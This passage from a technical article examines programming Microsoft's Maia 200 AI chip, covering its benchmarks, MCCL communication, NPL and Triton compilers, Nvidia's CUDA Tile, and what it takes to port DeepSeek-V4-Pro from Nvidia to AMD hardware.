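Xu and colleagues timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes relevant to inference, each time loading the inputs from main memory and writing the result back. When arithmetic was the limit, they reached up to 99.69% of peak speed in BF16 and 96% in the eight-bit format FP8. They attribute this to the overlap between copying and arithmetic. The percentages are relative to the peak of the chip they tested. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026) gives Microsoft's advertised BF16 peak as 1,268 Tflop/s, a figure that would fit the same 36 tiles running at 2.15 GHz. The best BF16 result is about 93% of this advertised peak.

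Xu and colleagues say they exceeded 90% of peak on matrix multiplications needing more than 58 trillion operations, but they may have meant 58 billion. If two square matrices took 58 trillion operations to multiply, each would have a side of about 30,700, and the multiplication would do twice as many operations per byte as anything in their test. At 58 billion operations, the side would be about 3,070, which is much more typical of a language model.

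The chip did much worse when memory was the limit, reaching at most 51.4% of peak bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the matrices. In BF16, the chip passed 50% only when the inputs and output together exceeded about 119 MB. Reaching so little of the peak bandwidth is a weakness for a chip that will spend much of its time generating tokens. The test also didn't go below 85 operations per byte, so it doesn't cover generating a reply for a single user.

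They write that Maia outperformed comparable GPUs and CPUs in both ranges, but they name none of them and deliberately give no comparison. Their results show that a well-written program keeps Maia's tensor units busy on large matrices, but not that it would finish sooner or cost less to run than one on Nvidia's Blackwell.

Attention is harder to run at full speed because it alternates between matrix multiplication and softmax. At Hot Chips, Microsoft showed a peak of 1.65 petaflops for its attention kernel, ServeTheHome reported. That exceeds the chip's BF16 peak, so at least part of the calculation must have used numbers narrower than 16 bits. If the matrix multiplications were in FP8, the kernel reached about a third of the chip's FP8 peak. The vector processor, which handles softmax, may be the bottleneck. It reaches about 3 Tflop/s per tile on 16-bit numbers, compared with 131 for the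 tensor unit in FP8. Microsoft's kernel interleaves blocks so that the vector processor can work on one while the tensor unit works on another.

The only whole model that Xu and colleagues ran in the August paper was Qwen 2.5 7B, which requires 197 matrix multiplications per token in addition to attention. They did not fuse the kernels, which would have combined neighboring steps and kept intermediate results on the chip, so there is room for improvement.

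The reported 2,434 tokens per second is more than five times what memory bandwidth allows for a single conversation. Storing the weights in four bits would raise that limit to only about 1,570. Xu and colleagues don't say how many conversations the chip served at once. In their setup, the model generates one token after 16,384 earlier ones, so each conversation needs 0.9 GB of KV cache. With caches of that size, the chip would have to serve about eight conversations at once to reach the reported speed at full memory bandwidth, or about 27 at the 51% they measured in the matrix test. A developer therefore cannot tell from this figure how quickly one user would get a reply.

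### Moving data between chips

PyTorch has a standard interface for collectives such as all-reduce. The programmer chooses the library behind it, which is NCCL on Nvidia's GPUs and Microsoft's MCCL on Maia. Code that uses only this interface should need few changes to switch between them.

Under MCCL, chips exchange data with the same kind of instructions and semaphores that a program uses inside one chip. The sender queues a send and the receiver queues a receive. When the receiver has a free buffer, it passes the buffer's address to the sender, whose network unit writes the data directly into the receiver's cluster memory or main memory. Both chips then update a semaphore. A tensor unit can wait for data from another chip the same way it waits for a local copy.

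How a program divides a multiplication determines how much data the chips have to exchange. Suppose eight Maia chips split `c = a @ b` as described earlier for eight GPUs, with an all-reduce to add the partial products. The arithmetic time falls to about 15 microseconds per chip. But each chip must receive at least 59 MB during the all-reduce, which takes 42 microseconds at its maximum network speed of 1.4 TB per second.

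Microsoft's kernels gather the inputs instead. If each chip holds an eighth of *a* and an eighth of the columns of *b*, it can collect the rest of *a*, about 29 MB, in 21 microseconds. It then computes its columns of *c*, with no partial products to add. Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides on Maia 100 also describe compressing the data before sending it. Using eight bits per number would cut the transfer to about 10 microseconds, short enough to overlap with the arithmetic.

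Dighe and Levin say MCCL overlaps communication with computation in this way, and breaks large exchanges into stages to reduce traffic. The stages suit Maia's network, in which each chip has 28 links of 400 gigabits per second. Twenty links connect the chip directly to the three others on its tray, and the other eight go through switches to the rest of the system.

For the all-gather test on eight chips, Xu and colleagues set the minimum time at either 4 microseconds of delay or the time each chip needs to receive its data at 1.4 TB per second, whichever is longer. The delay is longer until each chip contributes about 800 KB. They reached 78% of the ideal speed for small messages and 94% for large ones. They used early versions of two basic methods and say that more elaborate ones could do better.

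At Hot Chips, Microsoft reported almost 1.3 TB per second for all-reduce but a peak of 655 GB per second for all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other, according to ServeTheHome. The layout of the network may explain the gap. If Microsoft used eight chips on two trays, as in the all-gather test, four of each chip's seven destinations were on the other tray. Each chip's links to that tray carry only 400 GB per second, so an all-to-all could not exceed 700 GB per second. Mixture-of-experts models often rely on all-to-all to send tokens to experts on other chips, so they stand to gain less from Maia's fast local links.

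### What NPL controls and what a compiler has to work out

Programmers who want full control write the control programs in NPL, a language based on C++ that Xu and colleagues call NEPAL. In the matrix example, an NPL programmer would choose the block size, divide the work among clusters and tiles, assign the buffers, and set up the semaphores. They could also have the DMA engines transpose a matrix or change its number format while copying it. A program can store weights in a narrow format to save space, then convert them on the way to the tensor unit.

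Microsoft does not appear to have published a complete kernel in NPL, so outsiders can't judge how readable or long such programs are. The closest guide is the low-level Maia API for the previous chip, which Xu and Ramakrishnan compared with Triton in 2024. A programmer using the API wrote separate programs for the clusters, tiles and vector processors. With Triton, the programmer wrote only for the clusters, and the compiler handled the semaphores, memory and double buffering. The table compares programming Maia 200 with writing a CUDA kernel for an Nvidia GPU, on the assumption that Maia 200 divides the work as the previous chip did.

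| Decision | CUDA on an Nvidia GPU | Triton on Maia | NPL on Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide the work | Programmer | Programmer among clusters, compiler within them | Programmer |
| What runs next | Mostly hardware | Compiler | Programmer |
| What fast memory holds | Hardware for caches, programmer for shared memory | Compiler | Programmer |
| When to wait for data | Hardware for ordinary loads, programmer for asynchronous copies | Compiler | Programmer |

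Maia's Triton compiler therefore has to do in software much of what a GPU does in hardware. It has to decide which level of memory holds each block and for how long, when each DMA engine should copy it, and which semaphores connect the steps. A cautious compiler could make each unit wait for the previous one to finish, which would give correct results but leave most of the chip idle. The chip's predictable timing lets the compiler estimate how long a plan will take. Xu and colleagues expect compilers to deliver "reasonable performance" and experts to write the most important kernels by hand.

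Microsoft has not said how close its compiler gets. Xu and colleagues don't say which language they used for the kernels that came within 1% of peak, and there appears to be no published speed for a Triton-compiled kernel on Maia. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that on Meta's MTIA accelerator, Triton kernels for matrix multiplication consistently exceeded 80% of the theoretical limit and matched expert-tuned C++. Those kernels, however, used extensions that Meta had added to the language. This makes good performance on Maia plausible, though Microsoft's compiler would have to achieve it on a different chip.

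The choice between NPL and Triton will matter again when Maia 300 enters production in 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that the new chip keeps the same programming approach but divides the hardware among several pieces of silicon, with some memory closer to each computing unit. Software will have to account for that distance when placing data. Memory bandwidth rises by a factor of 2.5 and computing speed by up to 36%, so the break-even point falls to roughly half as many operations per byte. The vector processor also gets new instructions for softmax. To benefit from these changes, a team with NPL kernels would probably have to revisit its data placement and block sizes by hand, while a team using Triton could leave more of that work to Microsoft's compiler.

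## What is Triton, and does it compete with CUDA?

Triton is an open-source language and compiler for writing kernels. A Triton kernel looks like Python and describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler determines how a particular chip carries out those operations. Triton competes with the part of CUDA used to write kernels, but on an Nvidia GPU it still depends on much of the rest of CUDA, including PTX and the driver.

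### From a Harvard project to PyTorch's compiler

Triton began at Harvard as a way to write kernels that Nvidia's libraries lacked. cuBLAS and cuDNN were fast but covered a limited set of operations, so a new kind of neural-network layer could run slowly until an expert wrote a kernel for it. In *Triton* (2019), Tillet, Kung and Cox proposed a C-like language whose basic unit is a tile, a small block of numbers whose dimensions are fixed at compile time. The programmer writes a kernel as if it ran on a single thread, and the compiler divides the work among many.

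The programmer can also let an automatic tuner choose the tile size. The matrix multiplication code in the 2019 paper lists four heights, four widths and two depths, which gives the tuner 32 combinations to choose from. Tillet and colleagues reported that their matrix multiplications matched the performance of cuBLAS. One of their comparisons used a GeForce GTX 1070, which has no Tensor Cores, so compiling for it was easier than compiling for current GPUs.

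Tillet later joined OpenAI, which released Triton 1.0 in July 2021 with a syntax based on Python. OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021) addressed researchers who had never used CUDA, and reported that a 16-bit matrix multiplication written in fewer than 25 lines could match the performance of cuBLAS. That version ran only on Nvidia's GPUs, so at first Triton made only Nvidia's hardware easier to use.

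OpenAI also compared a softmax kernel written in Triton with one generated by PyTorch's compiler at the time. The PyTorch kernel was slower, which OpenAI attributed to the difficulty of generating CUDA code automatically. PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, introduced a new compiler called TorchInductor. For GPUs, it generates Triton code, and Triton's compiler handles the thread-level details.

TorchInductor generates Triton kernels from PyTorch code, so many PyTorch users run Triton kernels they have never seen. Slides by Intel give the example of `torch.relu(a + b)`, which adds two matrices and replaces negative results with zero. If PyTorch ran the two operators separately, it would write the sum to main memory and then read it back. TorchInductor generates one kernel that does both steps, which cuts memory traffic from five matrices' worth of data to three. Intel's script runs on Intel GPUs,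 but the generated kernel contains nothing specific to them.

### Adding two lists in Triton

This Triton kernel adds two lists of numbers, `a` and `b`, and stores the sums in `c`:

```python
@triton.jit
def add(a, b, c, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    inside = i < n
    total = tl.load(a + i, mask=inside) + tl.load(b + i, mask=inside)
    tl.store(c + i, total, mask=inside)
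```

Triton starts many copies of the kernel, called program instances, and gives each a number. If `BLOCK` is 1,024, a million pairs take 977 instances. Instance 3 handles positions 3,072 to 4,095. It loads the numbers at those positions from both lists, adds each pair and stores the results. The mask, `inside`, keeps the last instance from reading or writing the 448 positions past the end of the lists.

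Nvidia's CUDA version of this program describes what one thread does with one pair of numbers. The Triton source doesn't mention threads, although the programmer can adjust how many the compiler uses.

A PyTorch blog post follows a nearly identical kernel through the compiler for the V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. The compiler divides each block of 1,024 positions among 128 threads in four warps. Each thread takes four neighboring numbers, then four more, 512 positions further on. Four single-precision numbers fill 16 bytes, which a thread can load with one instruction. A CUDA programmer who wanted these wider loads would have to arrange them by hand.

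Triton saves little effort on a program this simple, as OpenAI acknowledged. It saves more on softmax, which finds the largest number in a row, subtracts it from every number, takes exponentials and divides them by their sum. In CUDA, threads that share a row have to exchange partial results and wait for one another when finding the maximum and the sum. In Triton, each of these steps is one line, such as `tl.max(x, axis=0)`.

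OpenAI's example gives each instance one row of 931 numbers. Triton's block sizes must be powers of two, so the kernel uses 1,024 places and fills the 93 spare ones with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these places don't affect the sum. The row stays in on-chip memory throughout, and the kernel reads the table once and writes it once. Using a separate operator for each step would take about eight passes over the table.

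### The path to an Nvidia GPU

Triton first converts the Python function into Triton IR, an intermediate form that does not depend on the chip. At this stage, an addition still applies to a whole block of 1,024 numbers. The next form, TritonGPU IR, specifies the target GPU and gives each block a layout that assigns each number to a thread. The compiler then produces LLVM IR, the form used by the open-source LLVM compiler project, and converts it into PTX, where an addition applies to two numbers in one thread. Nvidia's assembler, `ptxas`, turns the PTX into machine code, and Nvidia's driver loads it.

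Choosing layouts is one of the harder parts of this process. Nvidia's Tensor Cores need their inputs in a layout that differs between GPU generations, and AMD's and Intel's matrix units have their own layouts. A layout that makes memory reads fast is often wrong for the matrix units, so the compiler also has to move numbers between threads. *Linear Layouts* (Zhou, Rakhmati and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12% of the bugs filed in Triton's code repository concerned layouts.

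"Linear Layouts", a paper written mostly by OpenAI employees, uses the binary digits of each thread's number to work out which data the thread holds. In one example, two warps share a block of 16 by 16 numbers, and each thread holds a patch of two by two. Thread 10 of the first warp is 01010 in binary. The last three digits, 010, place its patch two patches from the left, and the first two, 01, place it one patch from the top, so the patch begins at row 2, column 4, counting from zero.

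Zhou and colleagues write each such rule as a matrix of zeros and ones. The compiler can then calculate how to convert any layout into any other, where it previously needed separate code for each pair. The change made real benchmarks up to 1.59 times as fast. It also makes new GPUs easier to support, but it still assumes that a chip has warps and threads.

On Nvidia's hardware, Triton replaces CUDA C++ and the NVCC compiler. Anyone can read and change the Triton code that compiles a program to PTX, but Nvidia controls the steps after that. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes CUDA's compiler, driver library and math libraries as proprietary, and presents an independent set of machine-code tools for one Nvidia chip, the GB10. Triton normally uses Nvidia's own `ptxas` and driver.

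### What a chip with scratchpad memory needs

Maia has no warps, so it can't use the second half of this path. Its compiler has to turn Triton IR into instructions for DMA engines, tensor units and vector processors. Meta's engineers had a similar problem with their MTIA accelerator. According to *Triton for MTIA*, they kept Triton's parser and wrote a new compiler for everything after Triton IR.

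Memory access was one of the main difficulties. A DMA engine copies regular pieces of data, given a starting address, a size in each dimension, and a stride (the distance in memory between one row and the next). Most Triton kernels don't provide these. In the kernel above, `a + i` is a block of 1,024 separate addresses. That suits a GPU, where every thread needs an address, but a compiler has to work out that the addresses are consecutive before it can use a DMA engine.

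An analysis in Microsoft's open-source project triton-shared traces how a kernel calculated its addresses and tries to reduce them to a start, a size and a stride. In instance 3, `tl.arange` produces a run of 1,024 positions and the multiplication shifts it by 3,072, so the load becomes a copy of 1,024 numbers starting at position 3,072. The mask becomes a limit on the size, so the last instance copies only 576 numbers.

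The savings are greater in two dimensions. Suppose a kernel loads a 128-row by 64-column piece of a matrix with 4,096 columns, and calculates each address as row × 4,096 + column. The analysis can replace all 8,192 addresses with one copy operation for 128 rows of 64 numbers, with a stride of 4,096 between rows. Maia's DMA engines have instructions for such copies in up to four dimensions, according to Xu and colleagues.

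This doesn't work for every kernel. A kernel that looks up entries in a table may read addresses that depend on its input, so there is no fixed pattern to find. A regular pattern can also be hard to recognize, for example when a kernel uses a remainder operation to wrap around the end of a matrix. On MTIA, the processor cores carry out the remaining accesses with individual loads, which use much less of the available memory bandwidth. Maia's DMA engines can also gather scattered data, so its compiler may have a better alternative to individual loads.

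Meta's compiler uses the analysis from triton-shared. It would make sense for Maia's compiler to use it too, but Microsoft does not appear to have said that it does. Neither Xu and colleagues' paper nor Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides on Maia 100 mention triton-shared.

A programmer can make the analysis unnecessary by writing a tensor descriptor, which states the base address, shape and strides directly. The Triton documentation page *'tt' Dialect* calls this "a portable abstraction" for the descriptors that Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator uses. On MTIA, the compiler can always turn a descriptor into a DMA copy, but *Triton for MTIA* notes that blocks of pointers remain the most common style, even for regular accesses.

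A kernel in standard Triton also can't take a slice of a block it has already loaded. A GPU kernel can load the slice again, often from a cache. On a chip with scratchpads, the second load may go to main memory unless the compiler recognizes the repetition. Meta added a command to its version of Triton that lets a kernel explicitly reuse part of a block.

Triton also doesn't let a kernel choose which part of the chip runs each instance. According to Meta's slides, this made efficient matrix multiplication hard to express for MTIA, whose processing units combine results by row and column. Maia's tiles can share data with their neighbors too, but Microsoft's compiler has to find opportunities to do so itself, unless Microsoft has extended the language as Meta did.

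### Which parts of CUDA Triton replaces

Nellis's comparison of Triton with CUDA holds for writing kernels and the first stages of compiling them, but not for most other parts of CUDA.

| Part of CUDA | Does Triton replace it? |
|---|---|
| CUDA C++, for writing kernels | Yes, for many of the kernels in AI models |
| NVCC, which compiles kernels to PTX | Yes, for kernels written in Triton |
| `ptxas` and the driver | No |
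| cuBLAS and cuDNN, the ready-made kernels | Only if someone writes the kernels in Triton |
| NCCL, which moves data between GPUs | No |
| Nsight, the profiling tools | Only partly |

The Triton project has its own profiler, Proton, but on Nvidia's GPUs it collects measurements through Nvidia's profiling interface. Developers have also written libraries of Triton kernels, such as FlagGems, which covers operators for language models, but these kernels still need tuning for each chip.

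Triton does only part of what CUDA does, so Microsoft needed to build a kernel library, a profiler and MCCL alongside its Triton compiler.

Triton is a serious competitor to CUDA for writing kernels. The serving engine vLLM, for example, got its best performance for most of its history from kernels that specialists wrote by hand in CUDA or HIP, AMD's similar language. Teams at IBM Research, Red Hat and AMD then developed a set of attention kernels in Triton. A vLLM article about the work cites as reasons the growing variety of accelerators and the growing burden of maintaining many specialized kernels.

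The Triton version's developers call it highly competitive across GPU platforms, with a single code base, in the description of a PyTorch Conference talk (2026), without giving figures. But vLLM now uses these kernels by default on AMD GPUs, and falls back on them where its other attention kernels lack a feature. A company that serves models with vLLM can therefore move from Nvidia to AMD without writing a new attention kernel.

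Triton is harder to support on Maia than on an AMD GPU, which, like Nvidia's GPUs, has threads, caches and a hardware scheduler. Xu and Ramakrishnan call Triton "hardware agnostic" in their slides, but that description applies only to the source code and Triton IR. The compiler's later stages are designed for GPUs, so Microsoft has to supply and maintain its own versions for Maia.

### Nvidia's tile language

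Nvidia introduced its own block-based way of programming GPUs, CUDA Tile, with CUDA 13.1 in December 2025. Programmers specify operations on tiles and the compiler manages the threads, much as in Triton. CUDA Tile is built on CUDA Tile IR, an instruction language similar in role to PTX, but with instructions that apply to whole tiles.

Nvidia intends code written this way to use Tensor Cores on different generations of its GPUs. This would ease the compatibility limits that Tensor Core code has had since Hopper, because Nvidia's compiler can choose suitable instructions for each generation.

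Nvidia also began connecting the new system to Triton. In January 2026, Nvidia's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* presented a backend that produces CUDA Tile IR instead of PTX. Triton normally divides each block among threads before Nvidia's tools receive the code. With the new backend, Nvidia's tools receive operations on whole tiles and determine how to divide them. Programmers turn on the new backend with a setting and can choose a backend for each kernel.

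The backend was at an early stage in January. Users had to build it from source, it worked only on Blackwell GPUs, and it lacked some of Triton's operations. Nvidia gave no speed comparison with the PTX route and listed benchmarking as remaining work.

Kernels that used blocks of pointers also ran slowly on it. Nvidia said the slowness was temporary and suggested rewriting the kernels to use tensor descriptors. Developers who follow this advice may help Nvidia's competitors, because descriptors also make a kernel easier to compile for DMA engines like Maia's.

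The backend leaves Triton source code as portable as before, but it gives Nvidia more control over how Triton runs on its GPUs. Nvidia's compiler would make some decisions that Triton's open-source compiler makes now, and improvements to those decisions would not benefit AMD or Microsoft. Developers who write directly in CUDA Tile depend more on Nvidia, since it targets only Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia has kept extending CUDA Tile since then. In September, Nvidia's *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) announced support for writing GPU kernels in Rust, a language known for preventing memory errors. Nvidia's research group also offers a tile language for Rust, NVlabs' *cutile-rs*. In October, Nvidia (2026) published kernels for Mamba-2, a model design that is an alternative to attention, in cuTile, the Python version of CUDA Tile. CUDA 13.5, released in November, added full support for Vera Rubin, the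 generation after Blackwell (Nvidia, 2026).

Most recently, on December 3, Nvidia's *Combine Tile Code and SIMT Library Calls in One Kernel* (2026) showed how a tile kernel can call older CUDA library routines written for threads. Developers can therefore adopt the simpler tile style without giving up those routines. A team that moved the same kernel to Maia would have to find or write replacements.

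### Lower-level languages

Triton's simplicity can make programs slower, because programmers can't directly control hardware features that the language hides. Zhou and colleagues point to FlashAttention-3, whose programmers used special instructions to pass data between threads without going through shared memory. Compilers for deep learning did not do this at the time, but the new layout system lets Triton generate some exchanges of this kind.

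In a 2025 post on Triton for Blackwell, Nvidia reported that Triton's matrix-multiplication kernels used relatively little of the GPU when K, the dimension that the two matrices share, was small. Programmers could increase GPU use by dividing the tiles further by hand. Nvidia expected the compiler to solve the problem eventually by applying warp specialization automatically.

PyTorch's *Warp Specialization in Triton* sets out a plan for adding this technique to the compiler. If the plan succeeds, kernels will run faster and remain portable. Other projects give the programmer more control instead. Gluon, a lower-level language from OpenAI that shares much of Triton's compiler, lets the programmer choose layouts and manage shared memory. Nvidia's CuTe DSL also exposes details of the GPU, and Google's Pallas and Amazon's NKI give programmers lower-level access to those companies' chips.

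Meta's engineers developed TLX, a set of extensions that adds optional low-level commands to Triton for controlling shared memory, asynchronous loads and warp scheduling. Since TLX leaves the rest of Triton unchanged, a team can use these commands in a few demanding kernels and keep the others portable. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* uses TLX to merge a matrix multiplication with the activation step that follows, so the intermediate result doesn't have to go through main memory.

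Kernels written this way are much harder to move between chips. A schedule tuned for AMD's CDNA4 GPUs may not suit Blackwell, even though programmers can use TLX on both. Maia has no warps to schedule, so programmers would have to redesign that part of the kernel. Simpson (2026) writes in *TLX.ops* that fast GPU kernels are "rarely one-size-fits-all" and depend on the GPU's architecture, the shapes of the data and the workload.

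Triton will probably help Maia most with the many small kernels that TorchInductor generates, because no one has tuned them by hand for Nvidia. Engineers have the most reason to write attention and large matrix multiplication kernels in Gluon, TLX or CUDA C++, so Microsoft will probably have to write its own versions in NPL or in Triton tuned for Maia.

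## How hard is it to move a model from Nvidia to another chip?

A team can often get a language model's Python code running on another accelerator within a day, but making it run correctly and fast for many users takes much longer. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on April 24, 2026. A day later it ran on AMD's MI355X GPU, but each user got only 2.4 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. Over 26 days, AMD's engineers made 31 sets of performance changes and raised each GPU's output from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*.

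The table divides such a move, or port, into stages.

| Stage | What can stay the same | What may have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The layers and their order | Device names and calls to CUDA functions |
| Operators | The mathematics | The kernel behind each operator |
| Custom kernels | The algorithm | The code, or the compiler beneath it |
| Number formats | The published weights, if the chip's software can use them | The weights, followed by new accuracy tests |
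| Communication | What each expert computes | The library and the placement of experts |
| Serving engine | How it accepts and groups requests | Cache layout and the way it launches kernels |
| Tuning | The benchmark | Block sizes, merged kernels and schedules |

### Is changing the device name enough?

PyTorch users don't have to change the device name to run a model on AMD's GPUs. It remains `"cuda"`, and AMD's translation layer, HIP, routes the calls to AMD's software, as *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) explains. For example, `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True` on El Capitan, a supercomputer with AMD chips.

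AMD therefore requires fewer code changes than Microsoft, whose slide for Maia 100 shows the device name changed to `"maia"` and an import added. But the name only selects a backend, and the model's speed depends on the kernels that the backend can find. On its first day on AMD, V4-Pro ran but could not have been used for a real service.

On Maia, a team would also have to look for less obvious references to CUDA. Model code often calls `torch.cuda` functions to check free memory or wait for the GPU, and some models load kernels that their developers compiled from CUDA. AMD can redirect the function calls because its software imitates CUDA's interface, but Maia needs an equivalent for each function.

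### Operators and custom kernels

According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 model would have needed hundreds of small operators in plain PyTorch. A backend that supports all of them can run the model, but it will be slow because of the traffic to and from main memory. DeepSeek replaced most of the operators with merged kernels written in TileLang, an open-source language that, like Triton, describes operations on tiles.

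A company that ports the model needs a TileLang compiler for its chip or its own versions of these kernels. AMD used both, first replacing a slow PyTorch version of the attention kernel with one in TileLang, then moving it to Triton (Shan, Quilici and Chen, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026).

V4's attention was new, so a good FlashAttention kernel was not enough. Some layers compress every four tokens into one cache entry, score the entries, and read only the most relevant. Others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and read them all. The chip needs kernels for compression, scoring and selection as well as attention.

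The selection step would be awkward on Maia, whose scratchpads suit operators that read the same addresses regardless of the data. In V4, the addresses depend on scores the model has just calculated, so a compiler cannot plan the reads completely in advance, although Maia's DMA engines can gather scattered data.

DeepSeek also wrote one large kernel, MegaMoE, that combines the experts' arithmetic with the communication between chips. The company tested the underlying method on Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips and found it 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions with separate kernels. The published code is in CUDA, so anyone porting V4 to a third kind of chip has to write an equivalent or lose most of that gain.

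### Number formats and accuracy

DeepSeek published V4-Pro with four-bit numbers for the experts and eight-bit numbers for attention. The model would fill 800 GB if every weight took four bits, and 1.6 TB if every weight took eight. The MI355X can do four-bit arithmetic, but AMD's software couldn't use the published weights on the first day, so Shan and colleagues had to test a version with eight-bit weights throughout. That version reads twice as much data for each expert. AMD's software gained support for the four-bit weights a few days later, which brought one of the largest improvements in the port.

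Four-bit formats also differ. MXFP4, which V4-Pro uses, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, while Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16. A model may therefore need a conversion step even on a chip that supports four-bit arithmetic.

Even with the same number format, two chips can give slightly different answers, because computers round after each addition and so the order of additions matters. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Kernels that split a long sum among different numbers of units therefore give results that differ in the last digits. DeepSeek gave up cuBLAS so that it could fix the order of addition in its kernels, which makes a token's result identical, bit for bit, whatever other requests the chip is handling. A team with new kernels for a new chip would probably have to accept small differences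 and decide how large they can be.

Serious errors can go unnoticed among these harmless ones. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving engine, had a kernel written for models whose internal width is 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. A check stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without changing the kernel, and for more than a week the engine ran V4-Pro at its default settings and produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found the cause and wrote the fix. If this can happen at Nvidia on Nvidia's hardware, a team on a less familiar chip needs to test whole answers as well as individual kernels.

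### Communication and the serving engine

V4-Pro's experts are spread across many chips, so a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates when these transfers can overlap completely with computation, so that they add no time. If *h* is the width of a token's data and *d* is the width of the expert's inner layer, processing a token with one expert takes 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. The overlap can be complete if the chip's peak speed divided by its network bandwidth is at most 6,144 operations per byte.

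Maia would pass this test only between chips on the same tray. The Maia 200 chip that Microsoft's engineers tested peaks at about 4,700 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Its links to the other three chips on its tray carry 1 TB per second, so the ratio is about 4,700 operations per byte. The links that leave the tray carry 400 GB per second, which raises the ratio to about 11,800. The four chips on a tray have 864 GB of memory, too little for 800 GB of weights and the caches of many users, so the experts would have to span trays. Real kernels run below peak, which makes the gap smaller, but a port to Maia would probably have to place experts differently than a port to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would.

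The serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, groups requests into batches and manages each user's KV cache. V4 complicates this because its two kinds of attention compress the cache at different rates. DeepSeek uses blocks that cover a common multiple of both rates. A 128-token block holds 32 lightly compressed entries and one heavily compressed entry. This bookkeeping doesn't depend on the chip, but the attention kernels have to read the resulting layout. AMD's own engine, ATOM, could at first hold only one conversation's cache, so it could serve only one user at a time.

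Engines also depend on the chip to launch kernels quickly. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes moving the preparation for V4's attention into a CUDA graph, a recorded series of kernel launches that the GPU can replay with little help from the CPU. AMD's engineers had to get their equivalent, HIP graphs, working for V4. Huawei does similar preparation on a small processor inside the Ascend chip.

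Serving the model across several machines was harder still. Nvidia's GB200 systems had a working setup on release day, and it performed up to five times as well as a B200 setup in some configurations. In June, Shan and colleagues reported that neither SGLang nor vLLM could yet serve V4-Pro across several AMD machines. Techniques that work separately on AMD can also perform poorly together. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) calls this AMD's "composability" crisis and gives the example of combining four-bit numbers with two ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

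### Tuning

Most of AMD's gain on V4-Pro came from replacing generic PyTorch code with proper kernels, so the 110-fold increase mainly reflects how incomplete the first version was. Large early gains are common. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's throughput rose up to 19-fold in three months on Qwen3.5, another open model, and 7.7-fold in 25 days on Kimi K2.5. The Kimi gain came from fixing how vLLM chose an attention kernel.

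Nvidia's software improved during the same weeks. At a fixed response speed, V4-Pro's throughput on the B200 rose from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on release day to nearly 500,000 in early June. A team that starts porting a model to another chip and aims to match Nvidia's performance as of that day will therefore probably finish behind.

Once the port is mature, a model can still cost less to run on another chip than on Nvidia's. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's GPUs delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's for eight-bit models served with SGLang on a single machine.

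### AMD's route: translating the source code

AMD offers tools that translate a team's own CUDA code into HIP. They replace CUDA's function names with AMD's, either in the source files or during compilation. Most programs then run with little manual work, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, Meta and AMD engineers describe training recommendation models on AMD's MI350X. These models choose which posts and advertisements to show, and use a wider variety of kernels and matrix sizes than language models do.

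Making the code run fast was harder. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes groups of 32 can waste half of each AMD group. AMD's MI350X also divides its computing units among eight pieces of silicon, each with its own cache, and these have to coordinate when their threads update the same number in memory. In the worst cases, when many threads updated one number at once, a kernel could take more than ten times as long as on Nvidia's B200. The slowdown was usually smaller. One attention kernel, for example, took twice as long.

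Another affected kernel checks whether the model is looking up valid rows in its tables. Every thread that found errors added them to a single shared counter, which could mean a million updates per batch. The engineers changed the kernel so that each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its errors in fast on-chip memory and one thread then updates the counter, which cut the number of updates to about a thousand. With 10% of the lookups invalid, the kernel's running time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

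The communication library had a similar mismatch. One of its methods sent data in units of 128 bytes, but AMD's caches use 64-byte lines, so each unit was split in two. A new method with 64-byte units doubled the speed of some collectives. This and other changes brought AMD's library from half the speed of Nvidia's NCCL to within 10 to 15% of it.

The work, together with changes to the models such as larger batches that use the MI350X's extra memory, made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. Across ten production models, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's speed, ranging from 82% to 130%. The comparison favors AMD somewhat, because Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, but runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts. Matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chip.

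HIP works because AMD's GPUs, like Nvidia's, have threads, caches and shared memory, so each CUDA instruction has a close counterpart. Microsoft could not take the same approach with Maia, which works too differently from Nvidia's GPUs for renaming functions to be enough.

### Translating compiled programs, and what the CUDA license forbids

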